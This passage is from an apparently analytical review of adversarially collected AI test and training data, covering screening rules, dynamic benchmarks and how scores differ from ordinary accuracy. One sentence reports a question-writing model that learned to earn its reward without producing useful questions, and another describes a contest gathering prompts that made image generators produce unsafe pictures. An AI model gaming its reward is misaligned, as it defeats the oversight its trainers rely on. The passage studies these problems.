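Adversarial training data helped on adversarial tests but usually did worse than ordinary data on other tests. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT, an older language model, beat one trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 9 points on the three test sets from *Beat the AI*. But on nine of twelve question-answering sets from other sources, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions, and on six the gap was more than ten points. One exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

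Kaushik and colleagues also trained some models only on the questions that had fooled a model, and others on a random sample of everything the adversarial group had written. The random sample usually gave better results, so keeping only the questions that fool a model, as builders of adversarial tests do, made the training data less useful. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, BERT gave exactly the right answer 42.6 percent of the time after training on the questions that had fooled a model, 51.9 percent after training on the random sample and 56.4 percent after training on ordinary questions. Mixing the adversarial questions with the original training data, as Li and colleagues did, reduced their disadvantage but did not always remove it.

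That study covered a single round. Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial data needed more time, and their results over twenty rounds partly support this. They tested each model on about 1,000 new statements that researchers had written about the ten passages without trying to fool any particular model. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. After twenty, the model trained on examples meant to fool a constantly updated model made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for people.

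The advantage did not extend to two language inference sets with different passages, where the models from all three groups scored about the same as the model they had started from. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

Both text studies used models that are now obsolete. Together they suggest that enough adversarial questions can teach a model more about material that will come up again, but that the benefit does not necessarily extend to new material. AVQA's small gains fit that pattern, although nobody has run the same controlled comparison on its questions.

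### Could the rounds continue forever?

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether repeated rounds must keep improving a model even under ideal conditions. In their mathematical model, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that errs on at most a small share, ε, of the current training mix.
2. Annotators find all the model's errors on the full task, without missing any or including false ones.
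3. Organisers combine the original examples with the failures from every round so far, in equal parts, to make the next training mix.

At the end, the answer to each example is decided by a majority vote of all the models. If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough. No model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any example, and the other two would outvote it.

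Real training leaves some errors. Suppose ε is 1 percent and the original examples represent the full task. The first model is then wrong on at most 1 percent of the task. The second trains on a mix that is half original examples and half the first model's failures. Even if all its errors fall in the second half, it gets at most 2 percent of those failures wrong. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2 percent of 1 percent, or 0.02 percent, of the task. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03 percent for the first and third models and 0.06 percent for the second and third. A majority vote can fail only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 0.11 percent. In general, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a constant multiple of ε².

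Further rounds have no such guarantee. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting them, there are cases where the final error stays at or above ε²/8. This is because a model can in effect forget what it learned earlier, as each earlier part of the training data becomes a smaller share of the total. After ten rounds, for example, the mix has eleven equal parts, so a model could get 11 percent of one part wrong and still meet the overall error limit of 1 percent.

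This is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that every series of rounds stalls after the third. With ε at 1 percent, the floor is also only about 0.001 percent, well below the 0.11 percent guaranteed after three rounds. To test whether bad cases arise in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on a standard set of small images and 50 times on a language inference set. They used only examples that one existing model could classify correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error still levelled off above zero, and runs that started badly did not recover.

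A more complicated design runs three series of three rounds and combines their results. It can reduce the error to a multiple of ε³, but it requires nine rounds of human work.

Disputed answers make this worse, because no model can learn examples with random labels, so they keep coming back as failures. Shirali and colleagues proved that when the share of such examples exceeds ε, they can grow to fill a substantial part of the training mix. This is a danger for visual questions, which careful people often answer differently. AVQA's lenient filter offered limited protection against it.

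The theory does not explain why AVQA stalled, because it assumes that developers can always train a model to a low error on the latest mix. AVQA's models answered only about a quarter of the test questions correctly even after training on all three rounds, which was due more to a failure to learn the earlier rounds than to forgetting.

### Rounds since 2025

Current models learn far more from adversarially collected data than earlier models did, and several teams have returned to collecting it in rounds against retrained models. They mostly use these rounds to train models rather than to build test sets, and they often automate some or all of the human work.

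The largest example still involves people. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that outlines every object in an image or video that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". People first checked outlines that an earlier model, SAM 2, had drawn for 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. The team trained the first version of SAM 3 on the results and used people's judgements to train AI checkers. The checkers then handled the easier cases, while people corrected the harder ones. Another model proposed phrases for absent objects that SAM 3 was likely to detect by mistake. The team retrained SAM 3 six times in this phase and seven times in the next, which covered new kinds of images. The finished model was about twice as accurate as earlier systems at this task. Repeated retraining can't explain all of this improvement, because the team also changed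 the model's design and used far more data.

In fully automatic versions, one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. *EvoVid* (2026) applies this to video and tests every version of the answering model on questions from every round, a comparison that AVQA's fooling rates could not provide. The original model answered 33.0 percent of the first round's questions correctly, and the version from the third round answered 38.0 percent. Each new version also did better than the last on the later questions, but those questions became harder faster than the model improved. The version from the first round got 20.5 percent of the second round's questions right, and the version from the second round got 18.5 percent of the third's. Someone who saw only these last two scores would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

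The question writer can also improve while the target model stays the same. *FuzzingRL* (2026) trained a question-writing model over several rounds against a fixed target, and the fooling rate rose each time. It stopped after the fourth round to keep the questions effective against other models too. A rising fooling rate is therefore poor evidence that the target has weakened, whether a person or a program writes the questions.

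Other teams no longer select only failures. *Vision-G1* (2025) used the latest version of its model to estimate how hard each remaining example was, then trained the model on those of moderate difficulty. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a question-writing model most when the answering model gave its most common answer about half the time. It had no human answer key, so it treated that answer as correct. This rules out true adversarial collection, because a question that the model consistently gets wrong would enter the data with the wrong answer marked as right.

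The questions became harder over three rounds, but the estimated accuracy of these automatic answer keys fell from 72 to 61 percent. One model's average score on seven tests rose from 40.41 to 44.53 percent, fell to 40.97, and then rose to 48.61. For another model, He and colleagues reported that the average rose from 43.56 to 45.69 percent, but the seven scores they listed average 52.4 percent before training and 51.3 percent after.

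Some evidence suggests that the rounds themselves can help. *VICO* (2026) trained one model to edit visual tasks to suit another model's current ability. Using a stronger image editor to prepare a fixed training set added 3.27 percent to performance, while repeating the process in rounds added 7.21 percent. These were edited tasks, not natural failures, so the result may not apply to sets like AVQA. In text-only work, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists several self-training methods whose improvement stalled or reversed over many rounds. It cites one explanation for the plateau in long runs, which is that the question-writing model had found ways to earn its reward without producing useful questions.

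## Screening finished examples, and collecting for sound and image generation

AdVQA and AVQA relied on live feedback from a model. The alternative is screening, in which builders gather finished candidates, such as photographs or exam questions, and then keep those that meet a rule for model failure. Screening suits material that nobody made to fool a model, such as pictures people have uploaded to a website. Its main limit is that builders can find only failures already in the pool.

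### What different failure rules keep

The choice of rule greatly affects how models score on the finished set. Suppose the builders screen 1,000 candidate questions with five models, and each model answers 90 percent correctly. All five get the same 50 questions wrong, and each gets another 50 wrong that the other four answer correctly. A sixth model, which the builders don't use for screening, also gets the shared 50 wrong, plus another 50 that the other five answer correctly. The table shows how the models would score under three rules.

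| Builders keep a question if | Questions kept | Score of a model used for screening | Score of the sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of the five models fails | 300 | 67% | 83% |
| one chosen target model fails | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| all five models fail | 50 | 0% | 0% |

All six models are equally good on the original questions, but their scores after screening range from 0 to 83 percent. The weakest rule leaves many questions that most models can answer. Humanity's First Exam (2026), for instance, started from questions that some model had already got wrong. The strictest rule leaves only the models' shared failures, which are also the questions a new model is most likely to get wrong.

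The example assumes that a model always gives the same answer, but many models vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. If the builders test each question once and keep the ones it fails, about 50 will remain, and the model will get about 25 of those right on a second attempt. A set screened on single attempts therefore tends to start with scores somewhat above zero, even for the model used in screening. If the builders require three failures in a row, only 12 or 13 questions will remain.

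### ImageNet-A and its discarded dragonflies

ImageNet-A, the 2019 collection of photographs that two ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, used a strict version of the one-model rule. Its builders first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that any confusion among them would be a serious error. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples*, mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals less about a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.

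The builders followed the same steps for every category. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users label the wildlife they have seen.

1. They ran both classifiers on ten different crops of each photograph and removed it if either classifier labelled any crop correctly or came close to doing so. This left 8,925 photographs.
2. They limited each particular confusion to 15 examples, because classifiers made some mistakes, such as taking a Persian cat for a lynx, far more often than others. This left 1,452.
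3. Graduate students who had memorised the categories picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them. They chose 80 dragonflies and could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

The classifiers failed on 11 percent of the dragonfly photographs, but this is an unreliable estimate of their error rate. Removing a photograph when even one crop was classified correctly lowers the figure, while blurry pictures and users' labelling mistakes raise it. The finished set also can't show which mistakes were common, because it includes no more examples of a confusion that occurred a thousand times than of one that occurred 15 times.

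The photographs were also very hard for classifiers that hadn't been used to select them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from the classifier used for selection, got about 2 percent of them right, although ordinary classifiers of the time scored at least 90 percent on standard ImageNet photographs from the same 200 categories. The builders estimated that people would get about 90 percent of ImageNet-A right. The classifiers seem to have shared many shortcuts, such as associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. For pictures of a swimming alligator, they gave answers such as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

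Although both designs are long obsolete, the result shows that screening against one design can produce a set that is also hard for other designs, if they all learned the same shortcuts from the same training data. In the six-model example, by contrast, half of the target model's failures were unique to it.

### Expert questions and several models

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, about 14 percent of which need an image as well as text. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) present it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500.

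Before a specialist could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models could not solve it. For a multiple-choice question, the models only had to do worse on average than random guessing, so it could pass even if one model chose the right option, if enough others got it wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models.

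People checked the questions only after this screen. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection. They narrowed the 13,000 submissions to about 6,000 candidates and published 2,500 of them. They also kept a private set to detect models overfitted to the public questions.

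Screening the questions with models first saved the reviewers a lot of work, but it also raised the proportion of faulty questions in the pool they reviewed. When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the screen. Some of these questions reached the finished test.

Question authors also had some of the live feedback that AdVQA's workers had. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for instance by adding more options. Authors could therefore revise a question until the models failed, so the test was built partly by writing against models and partly by screening.

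On the finished test, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent, and o1, an early reasoning model, 8.0 percent. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledged that these low scores were partly by design. They attributed the remaining correct answers to chance, since a model may guess right on one run and wrong on another, and found higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They kept questions that models sometimes guess correctly instead of screening more strictly, and warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

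Most people would fail this test, so a low score doesn't show that a model is brittle. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that can't answer it is missing a fact that almost nobody knows. By contrast, anyone who could see the television in AdVQA's photograph could read its brand.

In ZeroBench, published in early 2025, Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues applied the strictest kind of rule to visual puzzles. They wrote the questions by hand, dropped those that leading models could answer, and ended up with 100. All twenty models they tested scored zero. If the questions had been chosen at random, a zero would suggest that a model's true accuracy was below about 3 percent, since a model with 3 percent accuracy has only a 5 percent chance of missing all 100. The ZeroBench scores do not support that estimate because the questions models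 could answer had been removed.

A question that passes the screen may also become answerable when a model gets better tools. The documentation for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from 2026, lists two results for ZeroBench, one without tools and one where the model could run Python code. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tools on 388 visual questions of their own. Claude Opus 5 answered 30.8 percent correctly when it had to reply directly, and 51.3 percent when it worked inside Claude Code, a program that let it inspect the material over dozens of steps. Builders who screen questions against models without tools are therefore likely to keep many that the same models could answer with tools.

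### Training a model to find failures

Screening requires a good supply of candidate examples, which another model can generate. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three models and 1,000 COCO photographs. A questioner wrote questions about each photograph, a target model answered them, and a larger model, the verifier, judged whether each question was fair and each answer correct. The target stayed fixed, while the questioner was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to adjust a model so that it receives a higher numerical reward.

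The reward for each question was

reward = a × (new meaning + new wording) × valid × wrong − b × (1 − valid)

"Valid" is 1 if the question is grammatical, asks one thing, depends on the photograph and has one clear answer, and 0 otherwise. "Wrong" is 1 if the target's answer is incorrect, and 0 otherwise. The constants a and b set the balance between reward and penalty. The questioner therefore gets no points for a valid question that the target answers correctly, and loses points for an invalid question.

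The two novelty terms determine how much a success is worth. The score for new meaning is high when a question differs in meaning from earlier questions that the target got wrong about the same photograph. The score for new wording is 1 divided by one more than the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words. If nine recorded questions begin with "How many", the next one that does scores 0.1 for wording.

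These terms greatly affected the results. The table shows what happened when Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, served as both questioner and target.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Valid questions the target got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained, no reward for novelty | 89.7% | 66.7% |
| Trained, reward for new meaning | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Trained, reward for new meaning and wording | 83.4% | 47.6% |

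Without a reward for new wording, the questioner kept using a few templates that worked, such as "How many". AdVQA's workers also favoured counting questions. All four rows used equally capable targets and photographs from the same collection, so the differences in failure rate come entirely from the questions. The 66.7 percent rate mostly reflects a few templates that reliably fooled the target. The 47.6 percent rate is more informative because it covers a wider range of questions, but like any fooling rate, it does not measure how often the target fails on ordinary questions.

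Jain and colleagues sorted the questions by the skills needed to answer them. Questions from the fully trained questioner covered 126 skills, compared with 109 for the untrained one. Reading signs, logos and labels remained hard for all three target models, which had about 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Other weaknesses mostly disappeared in the largest target. For example, the failure rate on questions about small differences fell from 58.2 percent for the 3-billion model to 12.2 percent for the 8-billion model.

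The 8-billion-parameter target also failed more often when the questioner was larger. It got 29.4 percent of valid questions wrong with a 3-billion-parameter questioner and 39.0 percent wrong with a 7-billion-parameter one.

The questions became less natural as training went on, though a careful person could probably still answer them. Early questions were directly about objects in the photograph. Later ones identified an object by its texture instead of its name, or by its position, such as the traffic light just left of a train and south-west of a stop sign.

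It is also hard to be sure all the failures are real. There was no human answer key, so during training the verifier judged each answer by examining the photograph itself. For the published figures, Jain and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and compared its decisions with those of five crowdworkers per example. The crowdworkers agreed with Gemini on 80 percent of 2,000 judgements about whether a question was valid, and on 75 percent of 1,200 judgements about whether the target had failed.

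If about half the answers in that sample were wrong, two judges guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so 75 percent agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That may be good enough for comparing questioners, provided the judge makes similar mistakes with each of them. Turning the questions into a test set would still require people to check each one. The method also can't find weaknesses that the target and the verifier share. If both miscount the chairs in a room in the same way, the verifier will accept the wrong count.

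### When the output is a picture

Collecting failures from an image generator is harder still, because many different pictures can satisfy the same request. With no single correct answer to check against, someone has to look at the result to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest that Quaye, Parrish and colleagues described in 2024, collected harmless-looking requests that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Participants typed a request, saw the pictures that several generators made from it, and marked any they considered unsafe. For each marked picture, they also recorded the kind of harm it showed and how the request had caused it. As in AdVQA, participants tested their inputs on models as they wrote them, but here they judged harm rather than correctness.

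The first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of requests and pictures, and people annotated about 1,500 of them in detail. Automatic safety checks had passed 14 percent of the pictures that people considered harmful. If the organisers had screened the results with those checks, they would have lost these failures, which are arguably the most useful to know about because a company relying on similar checks would miss them too.

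An image generator usually makes a different picture each time it receives the same request, so a failure belongs to one request and one picture, and the same request may produce something harmless the next time. People also disagree more about what counts as harmful than about what is written on a sign. The generators in the contest are now out of date, but both problems apply to any test of this kind.

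### Hard tests that nobody screened

A worker can take in a photograph at a glance but has to listen to a recording from beginning to end, so trying out question after question about sound against a live model would be slow, and so would checking the results. In *AUDITA*, a 2026 set of questions about sound, the average clip lasts 37 seconds and the longest nearly eight minutes.

*AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this work by using quizzes that trivia enthusiasts had already made. Two thirds of its 9,690 questions come from these sources, and the rest from two existing data sets. A typical question asks the listener to name a film from its theme, a composer from a passage of music or a person from their voice. One quiz website supplied clips without questions, so the researchers wrote questions to match its categories.

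People answered 32.13 percent of the questions correctly when they typed their answers and 60.16 percent when they chose from four options. The eighteen models tested averaged 8.86 percent on typed answers and 15.65 percent on multiple choice. The multiple-choice average is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because the wrong options were very close to the right one. For a question about a singer, for example, the wrong options had to be real singers of the same gender, genre and era. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 17.02 percent on typed answers and 39.18 percent on multiple choice.

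AUDITA's human scores come from 1,517 answers by 87 people, who chose a category they felt comfortable with. Those answers cover at most about a sixth of the questions, while the models faced every category, so the true gap between people and models may be smaller. People also failed on two thirds of the questions they typed answers to. This makes AUDITA a poor measure of brittleness, because someone can hear a few bars of an opera correctly and still not be able to name it.

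Kabir and colleagues call AUDITA "adversarial" in an appendix, but they describe no step in which they used a model's answers to decide which questions to keep. The questions are hard because quiz writers made them hard for people. If the researchers had tested the questions on Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept only those it got wrong, about 8,000 would have remained, and Gemini's score would have fallen from 17 percent to around zero. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether a test's builders selected questions that a model had failed.

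*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a visual test from October 2026, looks much more like an adversarial set. People score 93.1 percent and the best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, scores 53.6 percent. The questions are about things a scene implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why someone has stopped running after a bus.

This set was not screened against models either. Trained annotators wrote 3,466 questions about freely licensed photographs and video clips, and three rounds of human review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers rejected most of the others because the answer was plainly visible in the picture or because people might disagree about it. Guo and colleagues state that they used language models only as test subjects and automatic graders. The gap of nearly 40 points therefore can't come from discarding questions that models answered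 correctly.

In selecting the 522 questions, the reviewers rejected any that could be answered by looking more closely. This excluded simple recognition, which models may handle better. The score of 53.6 percent therefore estimates GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on checked questions of this kind, not on everything people ask about their own photographs.

The published results also show roughly what screening would have done. On each of 503 of the 522 questions, at least five of 24 models failed. Keeping every question that at least one of those models got wrong would have removed at most 19 questions and lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by less than two points. Keeping only the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong would have removed more than half the set and left its score close to zero.

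*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), Elorian's announcement of the test it built with Scale AI, begins with a small screened set of six example questions. One shows a long shelf of law books and asks whether two more would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that there was too little space. Each model got all six questions wrong on all three attempts, so the examples meet a very strict failure rule. The models score zero on this set, compared with 53.6, 41.6 and 44.6 percent, respectively, on the full test.

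## How the score differs from accuracy on random data

GPT-6 Astra's scores on the full visual test and on the six questions picked from it are both correct, but they measure different things. Adversarial collection makes a score differ from ordinary accuracy in two ways. The question writers are trying to make a model fail, rather than asking for ordinary reasons, and the builders then discard every question the target model answered correctly. A published score combines both effects, but for AdVQA's target model we can roughly separate them, and discarding the correctly answered questions accounts for most of the difference.

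### Three kinds of accuracy

Let P be the mix of questions in an ordinary source, and Q the mix that people submit when they are trying to fool the target model. Three quantities then describe any model M:

- accuracy under P, the share of ordinary questions that M answers correctly
- accuracy under Q, the share of all submitted adversarial questions that M answers correctly, including those the target also got right
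- accuracy under Q given that the target failed, the share that M answers correctly among the questions the builders kept

A held-out test set estimates accuracy under P. A fooling rate roughly estimates accuracy under Q, but only for the target model. A score on the finished adversarial set estimates accuracy on examples from Q that the target got wrong, so the target's own score should be zero.

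P can stand for an older data set such as VQA v2 or for the questions people ask in daily use, which differ. Shirali and colleagues point out that a classifier with 95 percent accuracy can do badly in practice if real cases cluster in the 5 percent it gets wrong.

Their theory of repeated rounds accounts for the selection of failures but not for the change of writers, because it assumes ideal annotators who find every error. Real workers ask whatever they think will fool the target and adjust to its replies, so Q depends on both the target and the workers.

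### The three figures for MoViE+MCAN

The table gives all three quantities for MoViE+MCAN, the model AdVQA was collected against, using figures from both versions of Sheng and colleagues' paper.

| Quantity | Preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on VQA v2 (P) | 73.56% | 73.58% |
| Submitted questions not validated as fooling it (roughly, accuracy under Q) | 62.3% | 63.8% |
| Accuracy on AdVQA (Q, failures only) | 10.33% | 13.89% |

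All the photographs came from COCO, so the differences are mostly due to the questions. In the preprint, adversarial writing lowered the model's accuracy by about 11 points, and keeping only the questions it got wrong lowered accuracy by another 52. By this estimate, about four fifths of the drop from 73.56 to 10.33 percent comes from how the builders selected questions.

The middle figure is the least reliable. It depends on people judging a single reply, whereas the other two come from the VQA scoring software. That software rejects some wordings that people would accept. If people had also judged the model's answers on VQA v2, it would probably have scored above 73.56 percent, and the drop due to adversarial writing would have been larger than 11 points.

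The 62.3 percent also includes more than correct answers. It covers 42,595 questions whose writers did not claim to have fooled the model and 4,552 whose writers made a claim that the checkers rejected because the model was right or the question was invalid. If all 4,552 were invalid, leaving them out would lower the figure only to 59.9 percent. However, nobody checked the other 42,595, which must include some invalid questions and some model errors that the writers missed.

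The stopping rule gives extra weight to photographs on which the model is hard to fool. Suppose the model fails half of workers' questions about a crowded street and a tenth of their questions about a cat on a sofa. If workers stop at their first success or after ten tries, they submit on average 2.0 questions about the street and 6.5 about the cat. The fooling rate across all the questions is then 19 percent, although the average of the two photographs' rates is 30 percent. AdVQA's workers could skip a photograph after three failed attempts, which would have reduced this effect but not removed it.

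Each of these problems probably makes the 62.3 percent figure too high for a fair comparison with the other two. Adversarial writing therefore probably lowered the model's accuracy by more than 11 points, and selection lowered it by less than 52. Selection would still be the larger effect unless the model's true accuracy under Q were below about 42 percent.

### Why the target does not score zero

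MoViE+MCAN scored 10.33 percent on the preprint's AdVQA test set, even though people had confirmed that its answer to every question in AdVQA was wrong. The points come from partial credit, since an answer that the checkers rejected still earns 30 percent of the credit for a question if just one of the ten people whose answers make up the key gave it.

A few such matches are enough to produce the observed score. A model that matched exactly one person on a third of the questions, and nobody on the rest, would score 10 percent, so the observed score does not mean that the target model could answer one adversarial question in ten. In the preprint, all ten people agreed on 27.2 percent of the validation questions, and the target model scored almost nothing on questions of this kind. Its overall validation score was 10.24 percent, so it must have averaged about 14 percent on the questions where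 people disagreed. Current models can also gain some points by chance, because their answers vary from one run to the next.

### Scores depend on shared errors

Any other model's score depends on how many of the target's errors it shares, even if nobody tries to write difficult questions. Suppose builders draw 10,000 questions at random from an ordinary source. Model A, the target, fails 1,000 of them, and the builders keep those as their test. The table shows how A and three other models would do.

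| Model | Errors on the 10,000 | Accuracy on the 10,000 | Errors shared with A | Score on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
| B | 1,000 | 90% | 400 | 60% |
| C | 500 | 95% | 400 | 60% |
| D | 2,000 | 80% | 200 | 80% |

The score on A's failures is

score = 1 − (errors shared with A) / (A's errors)

B and C both score 60 percent on the test, although C makes half as many errors as B on ordinary questions. B makes another 600 errors on questions that are not in the test because A answered them correctly. D makes more errors than any other model but gets the highest score, because its errors are mostly on questions that A can answer.

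A model's score on an adversarial test set is weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary questions. Suppose model A answers 10,000 ordinary questions, and the 1,000 it gets wrong become the test set. A second model that scores 60 percent on that set gets 400 of those questions wrong. It could get all or none of the other 9,000 right, so its error rate on the full 10,000 could be anywhere from 4 to 94 percent.

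If a model's errors were unrelated to A's, it would score about the same on A's failures as on the full 10,000, so B would score about 90 percent and C about 95 percent. They actually score lower because B fails four times as often on A's failures as it does overall, and C eight times as often. The score is a good way to find out whether models share weaknesses, if we also know their accuracy on ordinary questions.

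Models can share many errors without having similar designs or training data, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 questions are hard, and two models each fail 55 percent of the hard questions and 5 percent of the rest, for a total of 1,000 failures each. If their failures are unrelated within each group, the models will share about 325 errors. Each would then score about 68 percent on a test made from the other's failures, compared with 90 percent on random questions.

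Real models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 language models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, against 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs.

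These rates compare two models' wrong answers on questions that both failed. They don't measure how often both fail, so they are only indirect evidence of how models would score on each other's failures. We can work out the score for one pair, though. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of all the questions, and both were wrong on about 22 percent. On a test made from either model's failures, the other would therefore score below 1 percent, despite an ordinary accuracy of up to about 78 percent.

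Multimodal models share weaknesses too. *AMVICC* (2026) tested 11 multimodal language models and three image generators on nine kinds of visual reasoning. Many failures were common to several models, though some were specific to one. Guo and colleagues labelled the main cause of each of 8,573 failures by 24 models on their visual test. On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80 percent of the failing models failed for the same reason. One common mistake was treating objects that overlap in a picture as if they were lined up in space.

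Shared errors can also change rankings, as in the example of B, C and D. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 text models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four standard test sets. When they ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples, the order depended on which model had done the filtering. On one language inference set, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were so close that a few questions could change the order, so chance probably explains some of the reshuffling. All 18 models are now obsolete, but rankings of newer models could change for the same reasons.

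### Can weights recover ordinary accuracy?

Statisticians often work with samples that contain too many unusual cases. If they know how much more likely each case was to enter the sample than to occur in ordinary circumstances, they can correct for it with importance weighting. Let e(x) be a model's chance of failing question x, and let p(x) and q(x) be the chances that x comes up under P and under Q. Then

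error rate under P = average under Q of e(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Questions that are twice as common under Q as under P count half as much, and questions that are half as common count double.

Suppose counting questions make up 10 percent of ordinary questions and 40 percent of adversarial ones. A model fails half of all counting questions and a fifth of the others. Its error rate on the adversarial questions is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32 percent. Each question's weight is its type's share of ordinary questions divided by its share of adversarial ones, which is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for a counting question and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for any other. The weighted error rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 1.5, or 23 percent, the same as the model's error rate on ordinary questions.

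This doesn't work for AdVQA because nobody knows q, the probability that a worker would ask a particular question about a particular photograph. Researchers could weight by broad question type instead, but the correction would be far too small. M4C, the highest-scoring model in the final comparison by Sheng and colleagues, scored 64.66 percent on AdVQA's yes/no questions, 38.01 percent on number questions and 21.62 percent on the rest. Weighting these scores by each type's share of VQA v2 gives about 40 percent, which is a little above M4C's AdVQA score of 36.57 percent and far below its 67.66 percent on VQA v2.

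Weighting the score by question type doesn't give accuracy on random data, because the questions within each type also differ. An adversarial counting question may be about half-hidden objects at the back of a room, whereas an ordinary one may be about two cats in plain view. Within each type, the builders also removed every question that the target model could answer.

Weights also can't correct for questions that nobody asked, because the formula requires q to be above zero for every ordinary question the model might fail. If workers learn that the model is good with colours and stop asking about them, its occasional mistakes about colour will be missing from the sample. AdVQA's validity rule leaves a similar gap by excluding questions that can't be answered from the photograph. People probably ask some of these in daily life, and a model can fail them by inventing an answer.

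Discarding the target's successes is less of a problem for measuring the target than for measuring other models. If we knew the right weights, we could still calculate the target's error rate, because a correct answer adds nothing to the error total and Sheng and colleagues published the number of submissions. For another model, we would also need its errors on questions that the target got right. In the earlier example, these are B's 600 missing errors and C's 100, and we cannot find out which model has more by reweighting A's failures.

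### What keeping every attempt would allow

If builders kept every submitted question and its correct answer, anyone could measure a new model's accuracy on all the submitted questions. Comparisons between models would then include their errors on questions that the target model had answered correctly. These comparisons would still not be entirely neutral, because the workers wrote their questions in response to the target's answers.

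A full record would also show which kinds of question are hardest and whether counting questions fooled AdVQA's target model unusually often. If it included the order of the attempts, researchers could calculate a fooling rate from only the first question about each photograph, so that photographs on which the model was hard to fool would no longer get extra weight.

With access to all the submissions, researchers could estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish adversarial questions from ordinary ones. If the training data had equal numbers of each, a question that was three times as likely to be adversarial as ordinary, according to the classifier, would get a weight of about one third. This would work only for kinds of question that appear in both groups, and the weights would be only as accurate as the classifier's probability estimates.

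The main objection to collecting answers for every submission is cost. AdVQA's preprint describes 47,147 submissions that were left out of the data set. Collecting ten answers for each would have required more than 470,000 answers, compared with about 285,000 for the questions the researchers kept. They could have saved most of this expense by collecting answers for a random tenth of the excluded submissions and counting each sampled submission ten times.

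### How a driving test recovers the accident rate

Researchers who test self-driving cars face a similar problem with rare failures, and have found a way to combine adversarial tests with an estimate of ordinary performance. Crashes are so rare that showing a car to be as safe as a human driver could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulates motorway traffic in which other vehicles sometimes make dangerous moves, and records how much more often these vehicles do so than real drivers.

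1. They used recordings of real driving in Michigan to calculate p, the probability of each manoeuvre in a given situation. A vehicle could change lanes to the left or right, or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking.
2. At each second of the simulation, they estimated how likely each nearby vehicle's possible manoeuvres were to cause a crash. They multiplied this by how often real drivers make the manoeuvre, so one that never appears in the recordings got a value of zero.
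3. They picked the vehicle with the highest total and made its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All other vehicles behaved as in the recordings.
4. They recorded q, the new probability of the manoeuvre, and weighted any crash by p / q.

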